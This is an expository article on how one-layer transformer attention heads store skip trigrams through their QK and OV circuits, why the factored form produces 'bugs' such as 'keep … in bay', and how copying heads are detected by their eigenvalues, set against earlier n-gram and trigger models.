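# Skip trigrams in language models: how attention heads learn the pattern A…B→C, and how it relates to induction

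## Tokens, attention heads and gapped word patterns

A skip trigram is an association between three pieces of text that a language model learns from its training data. The first can appear anywhere earlier in a passage, the second is the one the passage has just reached, and together they change the probability that the third comes next. For example, most readers would continue "She tried to keep the names of all her new neighbours in" with "mind". The clue is "keep", which is separated from "in" by seven words; after "in" alone, "the" or "a" is far more common. In the notation A…B→C, this is *keep … in → mind*, where "keep" is the source token, "in" is the current token and "mind" is the output token.

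People who study the insides of language models care about skip trigrams because a very simple model consists of little else. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They argued that a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer amounts to a table of adjacent word pairs plus several tables of skip trigrams.

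### From text to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which a tokenizer produces by splitting the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A token is often a whole word with the space in front of it, but the same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. For example, " Ralph" with its space is one token, but "Ralph" straight after an opening quotation mark becomes "R" and "alph". In most examples, a token can be thought of as a word.

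The model's task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this product as large as possible on the training text. A model learns *keep … in → mind* because the pattern raises the probability the model assigns to many real sentences.

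The probabilities come in two stages. First the model gives each possible next token a score, its logit. Then a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(C) = exp(logit of C) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds. For example, adding 2 to the logit of "mind" while leaving the other logits unchanged multiplies the odds of "mind" against any other token by e², about 7.4. A skip trigram in a transformer is an adjustment of this kind, and it can be positive or negative.

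A transformer's embedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and its unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits. Elhage and colleagues start with a "zero-layer" model that has only these two matrices. In this model, information from earlier tokens can't reach the current position, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer still contains this direct path from the current token's embedding to the output, and the path can express only pairs of adjacent tokens. In the neighbours sentence, this path can use only "in" to predict the next token.

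Real transformers have layers between the token embedding and the output. Each position in the text has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token there. This vector may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Some layers are feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position separately, and the others are attention layers.

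The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component of the model, as Ferrando and colleagues show. (This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues also leave out of their equations.) A researcher can therefore calculate how much one component contributed to the logit of "mind".

### What an attention head does

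An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add a separate result to the residual stream. Heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so "keep" can affect the prediction after "in" only through at least one head.

Consider one head at the position of "in". The head multiplies the residual stream there by a learned matrix to get a vector called the query. It multiplies the stream at every position up to and including this one by a second matrix to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that position, and a softmax over the scores gives attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

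attention from position i to position j = softmax over j of (queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. If training has adjusted the two matrices so that the query from "in" and the key from "keep" have a large dot product, most of the attention weight goes to "keep".

A third matrix produces a value vector for each position. The head takes an average of these vectors, weighted by attention, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". If the unembedding matrix converts the part that came from "keep" into a higher logit for "mind", the head has applied the skip trigram.

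An attention head's QK circuit determines where the head attends, and its OV circuit determines how an attended token affects the output. The second step does not depend on how the first arrived at its attention weights. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this separation, which explains both how a head can hold many skip trigrams and why it sometimes holds wrong ones.

### Patterns with and without a gap

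The word "trigram" is much older than transformers. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, so a bigram has two and a trigram has three. An n-gram language model predicts the last word of each n-gram from the words before it, so a bigram model uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two.

Such a model is essentially a table of counts. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, uses the example "party on Tuesday". The model estimates the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" by dividing the number of times "party on Tuesday" occurs in the training text by the number of times "party on" occurs. If the text contains "party on" twenty times but never "party on Tuesday", the estimate is zero, which is too low. Smoothing methods partly fix this by shifting a little probability to sequences that have not occurred, but long n-grams are still rare. Goodman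 tried lengths up to 20 words, with as many as 284 million words of training text, and found that the gains had leveled off by five to seven words.

A gap makes matters much worse for this kind of table. *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996) compares "gold prices fell to" with "gold prices fell yesterday to". Similar words are likely to come next in both, but a trigram model conditions on "fell to" in the first and "yesterday to" in the second, so the two share no table entry.

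Suppose only 100 different words could plausibly fill each position between "keep" and "in" in the phrase "keep … in mind". A three-word gap then gives a million distinct six-word sequences, and an n-gram model needs a separate entry for each, with enough occurrences to make the count reliable. The neighbours sentence has a seven-word gap, so it needs a 10-gram, and there are a hundred trillion of those under the same assumption. A skip pattern covers all of these sequences, at any gap length, with a single entry.

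Because the pattern matches regardless of the words between A and B, it also matches when A and B are unrelated. For example, "You may keep the receipt. My office is in" matches *keep … in → mind* just as well as the neighbours sentence does.

A skip n-gram is a pattern of n tokens with at least one gap of variable length, and a skip trigram is the case n = 3. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a study of how heads develop during training, uses the wider term for patterns with a longer run of tokens after the gap or with more than one gap. Its examples include "prevent … from" and "let … go". Unlike in "keep … in mind", the gap in these two phrases comes directly before the word to predict, so the model's current token is whatever noun or pronoun fills the gap. In "let the dog go", the skip trigram would be *let … dog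 → go*. A single dictionary phrase can therefore correspond to many skip trigrams.

### Gapped models before transformers

Language modellers were trying to use distant words well before neural networks took over the field, mostly for speech recognition. Rosenfeld reports an experiment that measured how much a single word at a fixed distance helps prediction. It used perplexity, which is lower for better predictions; a model that gives 100 words equal probability has a perplexity of 100. With one million words of text, predicting each word from the one immediately before it gave a perplexity of 83. Predicting it from the word two places back gave 119, and from five places back 139. The perplexity was still 139 at ten places back, compared with 141 at 1,000 places back, which served as the control. By this measure, almost all of the information that one word carries about another lies within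 the last four words, though a small amount extends much further back.

People evidently use information from much earlier in a document to predict the next word. Rosenfeld also describes a guessing game at IBM in which people who could see the whole document competed against a trigram model. In 40% of the cases where the people did better, the correct word or a related one had already appeared in the document.

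Fixed distances were an awkward way to capture this, because a model that used them couldn't apply evidence gathered at a distance of six to a distance of seven. Rosenfeld instead used trigger pairs, written A→B, in which an occurrence of A anywhere earlier in the document changes the probability of B. "Stock" raises the probability of "bond", for example. "Brest" raises that of "Litovsk" more sharply, but so rarely that the first pair is more useful to a model. Rosenfeld chose pairs by mutual information, which measures how much, on average, the occurrence of one word helps predict the other. For more than two thirds of words, the best trigger was the word itself, a result that also matters for attention heads. Adding triggers to a trigram model by simple averaging cut perplexity from 170 to 153. A more careful method of combining the evidence brought the total reduction to between 32% and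 39%.

A trigger pair has a source and an output but no current token, so "keep" would raise the probability of "mind" throughout the rest of the document, whether the current token is "in" or "the". The skipping models that Goodman tested do use the nearby words, but leave out one in the middle. For example, "Show Stan a good time" in the training text helps to predict "time" after "Show John a good". The gap, however, has a fixed place and length. Goodman tried many variants and found the word immediately before the prediction to be by far the most important one to keep. The 5-gram versions were mildly disappointing, with gains that peaked at around 10 million words of training text, but the trigram versions did better relative to their baseline.

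The closest relative of the transformer's skip trigram came later, in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, 2014), which describes each context by its number of remote words, skipped words and adjacent words. In "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", one feature for predicting "dog" consists of "brown", a skip of two, and then "over the lazy". The paper also allows "tied" features, which ignore the exact length of the skip. *Multinomial Loss on Held-out Data for the Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Model* (Chelba and Pereira, 2015) gives an example with "curiosity", a skip of unspecified length, and "the cat". With one remote word and one adjacent word, such a feature has the form A…B→C. Shazeer and colleagues' best model included features of this form, with gaps of up to ten words.

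Adding skip features of comparable size to ordinary 5-grams lowered the model's perplexity from 70.8 to 54.2 on a benchmark of roughly 0.8 billion words. Skip features without the ordinary n-grams reached only 69.8, so the gapped patterns supplemented the contiguous ones rather than replacing them. The best version came within 3% of the strongest recurrent neural network of the day and trained in 24 hours, compared with 240 for the network.

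It did so with 33 billion parameters, because every pattern had a separate entry in a matrix. An attention head has far fewer parameters. The older model adds up the weights of all matching features and then normalises, whereas a transformer adds contributions as logits, so they multiply the odds.

### Where the name comes from, and its two uses

Elhage and colleagues credit the name "skip trigram" to the word-embedding research of Mikolov and colleagues, rather than directly to the skipping models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes a skip-gram model that takes one word and predicts the words before and after it, within a range of up to ten. Its purpose is to produce useful word vectors. It does not predict the next word of a text, and it has no counterpart to the current token B. The skip trigram is closer to the earlier sense of "skip-gram"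 in *A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling* (Guthrie, Allison and colleagues, 2006), which uses the term for an n-gram that may leave out tokens, as a remedy for sparse data.

They use the term strictly to mean a source token, a gap, then a current token (which they call the "destination") followed directly by the output token. All three are particular tokens, and the association between them is stored in the model's weights. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) keeps this pattern, but its "skip-gram rules" relate features instead of particular tokens, so the source can be something like "Canadian city" instead of one city's name. These features are directions in a model's activations, identified by a trained decomposition.

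In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) stretch the term further by applying it to what induction heads do, which is to complete a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. They write the pattern as A B … A → B: if "Mr. Dursley" has appeared before, then "Dursley" becomes likely after the next "Mr." The output still directly follows the current token, so this looks like an ordinary skip trigram, and a model could store *Dursley … Mr. → Dursley* as one. But it would need separate entries for *Wonka … Mr. → Wonka* and every other name. In the induction pattern, A and B can be any two tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in the training data. The looser usage gives the same name to a stored fact about three tokens and a general procedure for repeating text, although a transformer needs quite different mechanisms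 for each.

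## How one attention head stores a skip trigram

A head in a one-layer model stores *keep … in → mind* as two numbers, each in a separate table. One number sets how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and the other sets how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind". Both tables are implicit in the model's weights, and Elhage and colleagues showed how to calculate them by multiplying weight matrices together.

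The models were attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward layers. A typical model had 12 heads with 64 dimensions each and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

### The path expansion

Write each token as a vector t that has a one in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E turns the token at position i into the starting residual stream, xᵢ = W_E tᵢ. Each head h then adds its output to the stream:

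output of head h at position i = Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ xⱼ

Here Aʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. These two always occur together, so it is convenient to write their product as W_OV. Multiplying the final stream by the unembedding matrix W_U then gives one term for each part:

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

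This step, which Elhage and colleagues call path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from the tokens to the output. A 12-head model has 13 terms, one for the direct path (W_U W_E) and one for each head.

The attention weights come from a similar product. If W_QK stands for W_Qᵀ W_K, the query and key matrices combined, then

Aʰᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E tⱼ / √d)

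Multiplying a matrix by one of the t vectors just picks out a row or a column. The model therefore reduces to three kinds of matrix, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

| Matrix | Tokens it relates | Meaning of one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, W_U W_E | current B and output C | what B adds to the logit of C whenever B is the current token |
| QK matrix, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | current B and source A | the attention score from B to A, before division by √d |
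| OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E | source A and output C | what the head adds to the logit of C if it puts all its attention on A |

So *keep … in → mind* corresponds to the QK entry for "in" and "keep" and the OV entry for "keep" and "mind". No matrix relates all three tokens, which turns out to matter a great deal. (Some papers write the products in the opposite order. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, treat vectors as rows, so their OV matrix is W_E W_OV W_U.)

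These equations leave out position. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, position enters only through the queries and keys, so it can change where a head attends but not how an attended token affects the output. Many other models add position to the residual stream. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which analyzes one-layer models with a single head, therefore splits the QK and OV circuits into parts that depend on tokens and parts that depend on positions. A skip trigram uses the token parts, so it works at any gap length.

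Layer normalisation is easy to handle in a model this shallow. Before the attention layer, each position's residual stream depends only on its own token, so Elhage and colleagues could normalise every embedding in advance and then ignore the step.

### Reading the two circuits separately

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying an OV matrix on its own, even though the softmax makes a transformer's output a complicated function of its input. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every head's attention weights, and then running it again with the recorded weights in place of newly calculated ones. In the second run every Aʰᵢⱼ is a constant, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and each earlier token adds its own contribution. The QK matrices determine the recorded weights, and the OV matrices and the direct path determine the logits once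 those weights are fixed.

If the head puts 85% of its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", attending to "keep" adds exactly the same amount to each logit in both cases.

The argument applies to one text at a time. Replacing "keep" with "bear" would change both the contribution and the attention weights, and a calculation with frozen weights would leave out the change in the weights.

Reading an OV matrix in isolation has also predicted a head's behaviour well in a larger model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines a head in one of the last layers of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. Based on the head's weights, 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary should be among the ten it suppresses most when it attends to them. On web text, when the head attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

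### The size of the tables

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each QK or OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries. A 12-head model has 24 of these matrices, with 60 billion entries in total, and each head assigns a value to 125 trillion possible triples of tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, because anyone can look up an entry and see what it means, but no one can keep all the entries in mind. In practice, they searched for the largest entries.

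The entries in the two big tables are far from independent. The head's four weight matrices have 64 × 768 entries each, or fewer than 200,000 in total. The rest of the information in the tables comes from the embedding and unembedding matrices, which all the heads share. Each table also has rank at most 64, because the head has only 64 dimensions.

A rank-one matrix is like a multiplication table. Each row and each column has a number, and each entry is the product of the two. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that W_OV has a row and a column for every dimension of the residual stream, but its rank is only the width of the head. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices can't increase the rank, so for a head of width 64, the full OV matrix has a rank of at most 64 despite its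 50,000 rows.

Because the matrix has low rank, a researcher can store it as two thin factors with 6.4 million numbers between them, and can find its eigenvalues from a 64 × 64 matrix. But the low rank also means training can't set each entry separately, so a change in the weights that strengthens one pattern will slightly change many others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss unintended connections of this kind in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central problem for explaining how a model works in general, rather than just why it gave one particular output.

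QK scores from different current tokens aren't comparable, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row. If "in" gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0 and "at" gives them 14, 12 and 10, the attention weights are identical. A search for the largest entries in the whole matrix would find the row for "at" and miss the row for "in". Elhage and colleagues mention this problem and say there is no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

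### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the text so far is "keep it in", preceded by a special token that marks the start of the text. From "in", one head gives "keep" a score of 4, the start token a score of 2, and both "it" and "in" itself a score of 0. (These are scores after the division by √d.) The exponentials of these scores add up to about 64, so the softmax gives the following weights:

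| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of text | 2 | 7.39 | 0.115 |
| keep | 4 | 54.60 | 0.853 |
| it | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

Suppose the head's OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 3, and the other three tokens have entries of 0 for "mind". The head adds 0.853 × 3, or about 2.56, to the logit of "mind". This multiplies the odds of "mind" by e^2.56, which is about 13. If the probability of "mind" would be 1% without the head, the head raises it to almost 12%.

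The current token matters because it selects the row of scores. If "the" in "keep up the" gives the start token a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0, "keep" gets less than 2% of the attention. The OV entry is still 3, but the head adds only about 0.05 to the logit of "mind", which raises its odds by about 5%.

A strong skip trigram therefore requires two large entries, and training has to adjust both. How much the head adds also depends on the rest of the text, because the head's attention weights across all the tokens sum to one.

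### What two tables can't express

Elhage and colleagues describe a head as storing its triples in a factored form. For source token a, current token b and output token c, the effect on the logit is roughly

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is the attention weight and f₂ is the OV entry. This is a very economical way to store patterns. Suppose that 100 different current tokens should each make the same 100 outputs more likely if "keep" came earlier. A separate entry for every triple would take 10,000 numbers, but the factored form takes 200.

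The saving limits which sets of skip trigrams a head can store, because the formula has no term that involves b and c together. For example, to support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV matrix has to raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when it attends to "keep". The head therefore also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

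No choice of weights avoids this. Let p and q be the attention that "keep" gets from "in" and from "at", and let u and v be the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and to "bay". The head's contributions are:

| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| after "in" | pu | pv |
| after "at" | qu | qv |

This is a multiplication table, so its rank is one. Equivalently, its determinant is zero:

(pu)(qv) − (pv)(qu) = 0

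The ideal table has a positive number, say 2.56, for both "in mind" and "at bay", and zero for the other two combinations. Its determinant is 2.56², or about 6.6, so its rank is two, which a single head can't produce.

The equation also shows that a head can't make both errors small, because the product of the two wrong entries always equals the product of the two right ones. If both right entries are 2.56, then reducing "in bay" to 1.28 raises "at mind" to 5.12.

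Widening the head from 64 dimensions to the size of the whole vocabulary would not remove this limit, because the OV circuit would still take only the source token as its input. The limit applies only to patterns that share a source token. A wide enough head could store *keep … in → mind* and *hold … at → bay* without mixing them up, because "keep" and "hold" have separate entries in both matrices.

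Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, describe how the same dilemma arises in training. To make "mind" more likely after "keep … in", training can either increase the attention from "in" to "keep", which also makes "bay" more likely, or shift the output of "keep" towards "mind", which weakens "keep … at bay".

The harm from a wrong entry depends on how probable the wrong token already was. Suppose "bay" has a probability of 0.01% after "in". Multiplying its odds by 13 raises its probability to about 0.13%, so the correct token loses only about a thousandth of its own. The same head raises "mind" from 1% to almost 12% in texts where "mind" may well be right. But an unwanted token that started at 5% would rise to about 40%, a serious error. Elhage and colleagues thought the factored form was probably a worthwhile tradeoff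 for the model overall.

### Two ways to repair the error

The rest of the model can correct a head's mistakes. One way is to use the direct path, which relates exactly the two tokens that the head can't, the current one and the output. Suppose the head adds 2.56 in all four cases, and the direct path has an extra −2.56 for "in" followed by "bay" and for "at" followed by "mind". The sum is the table that the model needs:

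| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| after "in" | 2.56 + 0 = 2.56 | 2.56 − 2.56 = 0 |
| after "at" | 2.56 − 2.56 = 0 | 2.56 + 0 = 2.56 |

However, the direct path makes this correction even when "keep" isn't in the text, and the odds of "bay" after "in" are then 13 times too low. This barely hurts the model's predictions overall if the pair is rare, but hurts them a lot if it is common. The correction also has a fixed size, while the head's contribution varies with its attention. If "keep" gets half as much attention in a longer text, the head adds only 1.28, but the direct path still subtracts 2.56.

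*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) uses a hand-built example to show how much this sort of correction can do. The paper treats simple facts as triples, such as "Astrid born_in Singapore", and asks how many of them an attention layer can store. These triples are like skip trigrams without a gap. "Astrid" is the source token, "born_in" is the current token and "Singapore" is the output. In the example, Astrid was born in Singapore but lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. Astrid's two facts need a rank-two table, as do the two phrases with "keep".

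Wong's single head still ranks the right country first for all six facts. It splits its attention equally between the person and the current token, so "born_in" adds 1 to the score for "Singapore" and "lives_in" adds 1 to the score for "Malaysia". Bernard adds 2 to "Singapore", Colin adds 2 to "Malaysia", and Astrid adds nothing. The current token therefore determines which country ranks first for Astrid, but Bernard's and Colin's larger contributions outweigh it.

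The predictions are not very confident, though. After "Bernard lives_in", Singapore has a logit of 2 and Malaysia has 1, so the probability of Singapore is only about 73% even with no other candidates. Similarly, a language model may rank "mind" above "bay" after "keep … in" simply because "in mind" is more common, while still giving "bay" more probability than it should.

The other repair is to use a second head, because two rank-one tables can add up to a table of rank two. Suppose the first head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.85 from "in" and 0.05 from "at", and the second head has these weights reversed. If the first head's OV entries are 3.02 for "mind" and −0.18 for "bay", and the second head's are also reversed, the total is 2.56 for each correct phrase and practically zero for each wrong one. The small negative entries are necessary because a softmax never gives a token an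 attention weight of exactly zero.

The two heads don't have to store one skip trigram each. The first could attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and raise only "mind". The second would then attend to "keep" only from "at", lowering "mind" by the same amount and raising "bay". The heads' combined output would be about the same, but someone who read only the first head's tables would conclude that the model had learned "keep … at mind".

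A second head corrects the error only when "keep" is present, so it avoids the main drawback of the direct path. But the layer has only 12 heads. "Keep" also occurs in "keep … under wraps", "keep … on track" and "keep … to myself". Together with "in mind" and "at bay", these give five current tokens with five different outputs. An exact table for them has rank five and needs five heads if the direct path doesn't help. A head that attends mainly from "at" can also serve other source tokens, such as "hold", but a language has many more than 12 current tokens that matter. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that when more skip trigrams share a source token than there are heads, the model can't simply give each one its own head. It may then spread the patterns over several heads in a more complicated way.

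### The errors in trained models

Elhage and colleagues found many of these unwanted combinations in the weights of their one-layer models and called them skip-trigram "bugs". They slightly favored interesting examples when choosing which to publish, but reported that such entries were very common. One example pairs the source token "Lloyd" with the output "Catherine", which they trace to the name Catherine Lloyd Burns. Another involves QCanvas, a class in the Qt programming library that works with images called pixmaps.

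Names are especially prone to this because tokenizers often split them. Suppose an earlier "Lloyd" should make "loyd" more likely after "L" and "atherine" more likely after "C". If one head does both, it also makes "Cloyd" and "Latherine" more likely. These mistakes would baffle someone who saw only the output, but someone could predict them from the two tables.

However, the weights don't show whether a pattern is a bug or intended. "Keep … in bay" and "keep … in mind" can have equally large entries, and a person has to know English to tell that the first is wrong. A large entry also doesn't show that the whole model makes the mistake, since the direct path or another head may cancel this head's effect.

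Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the bugs increase the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. They raised this as an open question, along with whether the same bugs persist in larger models. They expected other effects to hide the bugs there, but not completely.

In the closest later measurement, Wong trained very small attention layers on random databases of up to 200 triples. The layers had one to four heads, with at most six dimensions each. Wong tested 3,947 random pairings of a layer and a database, counting how many triples each layer could complete after training.

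To compare them, Wong used a version of rank for three-dimensional tables. The rank of a database is the smallest number of three-way multiplication tables that add up to it. For a layer, Wong estimated the rank as the width of the residual stream plus the number of heads times the width of their OV circuits. The results depended heavily on how confident the layer had to be:

| Requirement for the correct token | Largest database that a layer could store |
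|---|---|
| highest logit | rank up to 80, for layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 |
| probability of at least 75% | about 3 to 4 times the layer's rank |
| probability of at least 95% | about 1 to 2 times the layer's rank |
| probability of at least 99% | less than the layer's rank |

Unwanted combinations take probability away from the correct token, so a higher probability threshold leaves less room for them. The decline down the table therefore roughly indicates how much capacity it takes to suppress them. A tiny layer can rank the correct token first for many triples, but it can give that token a high probability for far fewer. The comparison is imperfect because a layer can also miss a high threshold for other reasons, such as too little training.

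Wong also found that widening the OV circuits improved accuracy more than widening the QK circuits. Layers with the same total number of weights did better when more of those weights were in the OV circuits. This suggests that storing the outputs takes up more of a head's capacity than choosing where to attend, at least for two-token inputs, where the head has few positions to choose from.

These experiments don't provide the missing figure for loss. Random databases lack the word frequencies of real text, which make a pair like "in bay" unlikely from the start. Wong also tested the layers only on pairs that occur in the database. Wong notes that their predictions for nonsensical inputs such as "Malaysia born_in" were not checked, although a layer that stores its facts in factored form will give some answer to those too.

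### Adding a three-way term

Other designs can relate the three tokens directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose a layer called HyperAttention, which gives attention weights to pairs of earlier positions instead of single ones. In "keep the deadline in", the pair "keep" and "deadline" would get a weight and could make "mind" more likely, without generally making "bay" more likely after "keep … in". By their definition, one member of the pair can also be the current position, so the layer could have an entry for "keep" and "in" together, which an OV matrix lacks.

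The drawback is the amount of computation, since a text of 2,048 tokens has about 4 million pairs of positions but more than 8 billion triples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that rearranging the sums avoids most of this computation if the layer has no softmax, and they propose an approximation for layers that do. They base their claim that HyperAttention would reduce skip-trigram bugs on the formulas, not on measurements of how often the errors occur.

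Ordinary transformers already have a component that can do something similar. A feed-forward layer after the attention layer receives the sum of the current token's embedding and whatever the heads have added, and it can respond to combinations of the two. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, studied a version in which this is easy to see. They trained a one-layer model on simple children's stories, with a "bilinear" feed-forward layer that multiplies pairs of numbers:

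g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Suppose one row of W responds to what a head adds when it attends to "keep", and the corresponding row of V responds to the embedding of "in". The product of these responses is large only when the layer receives both inputs, so it can make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" without doing so after "keep … at".

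Pearce and colleagues could read such interactions directly from the weights. They looked for the pairs of attended and current tokens that most strongly predicted a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the top 100 pairs combined a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a later comma or colon.

Pearce and colleagues also saw signs that the feed-forward layer was correcting simpler predictions. One of the strongest components of its effect on the output "swim" lowered the probability of "swim" in passages that contained related words, where a skip trigram would tend to raise it. Many other output tokens had a similar component. They hypothesize that the layer cancels the attention heads' crude predictions and replaces them with ones that use more of the context. If they are right, a model with feed-forward layers could have many skip-trigram bugs in its heads and still make few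 of the corresponding mistakes.

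## The skip trigrams found in one-layer models

Most of the skip trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found in their one-layer models repeat something from earlier in the text. For instance, if "perfect" appeared earlier, one head makes it more likely to appear again after "looks" or "is". The rest are set phrases, programming conventions and a few facts about the world.

### How they searched

Elhage and colleagues looked for the largest entries in each head's tables. For each example in the paper, they chose by hand a source token that showed something interesting. They then listed the current tokens with the highest QK scores for it and the output tokens with the highest OV entries, using an ellipsis wherever they skipped some. They also published unselected lists for several models so readers could check whether the examples were typical.

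A list like that needs a rule for which source tokens come first. Schoeninger (2023), in notes for a reading group, gives the rule for a model with 12 heads:

priority of A = (highest QK score for A) × (highest OV entry for A) × (frequency of A)^0.1

The first factor is large if at least one current token attends strongly to A, and the second is large if A strongly raises at least one output. Frequency has little effect, since a token 1,000 times as common as another gets only about twice the priority. A strong pattern involving a rare word can therefore rank near the top even if it almost never applies.

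### Copying

Elhage and colleagues found that in most heads, the OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. The QK circuit restricts this copying by making the current token attend mainly to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* uses the row for "perfect" as its example, where the current tokens are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", all of which can come directly before "perfect". A word like "of" rarely does, so attending to "perfect" from "of" would seldom help a copying head predict the next token.

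Rosenfeld's trigger pairs also let a word raise its own probability, but a copying head is more selective and raises it mainly where the word would fit.

The simplest form of copying is A…B→A, where the output is the source token itself. In a looser form, A…B→A′, the output is a similar token. For example, attending to "perfect" also raises the logits of "super", "absolute" and "pure", though by less than the logit of "perfect" itself. This is probably partly because the OV matrix has low rank, so the head can't fully separate tokens with similar embeddings.

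Another form depends on the tokenizer. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but after an opening quotation mark the name becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in words that split this way. From "R", they attend to an earlier token that might be the complete word and raise the logit of the remaining piece: *Ralph … R → alph*. The earlier token contains both the piece just read and the piece to predict. Elhage and colleagues point out that this lets a one-layer model imitate, in a special case, the induction heads of deeper models.

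They describe all this as a primitive kind of in-context learning, in which the model adapts its predictions to the current text without changing its weights. For example, a text about someone called Ralph makes the name more likely, but only for the rest of that text.

Copying can also cause errors. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives the invented example "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot", where the pattern *dog … hot → dog* favors "dog" although the right word is "day". Unlike the bugs that come from splitting a pattern between two tables, this mistake could also occur in a model with a separate entry for every triple, because "hot dog" may well be more likely than usual in many texts that mention a dog. The word "panting" is evidence against "dog" here, but the skip trigram leaves it out.

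### The eigenvalue test

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to detect copying heads without reading their tables, and they used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only stretches, shrinks or flips:

Mv = λv

If M is a head's full OV matrix, an eigenvector v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. The combination may be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as the different capitalizations of one word. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two opposed groups of tokens. For example, attending to singular words might raise the logits of singular words and lower those of plural words, while attending to plural words does the reverse.

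A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. Elhage and colleagues saw this distribution in their models' OV circuits before training. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which would be very unlikely by chance. A simple score summarizes the balance. *An induction head in disguise*, a LessWrong post that applies the method to another model, calculates it as follows:

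copying score = (sum of the real parts of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their magnitudes)

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and close to 0 if they balance out. Using this kind of measure, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models were significantly copying. They got the same impression from reading the tables.

A high score doesn't prove that every token copies itself, however. Consider an invented OV matrix for a vocabulary of two words:

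| | change in logit of "red" | change in logit of "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| attending to "red" | −1 | +2 |
| attending to "blue" | −3 | +4 |

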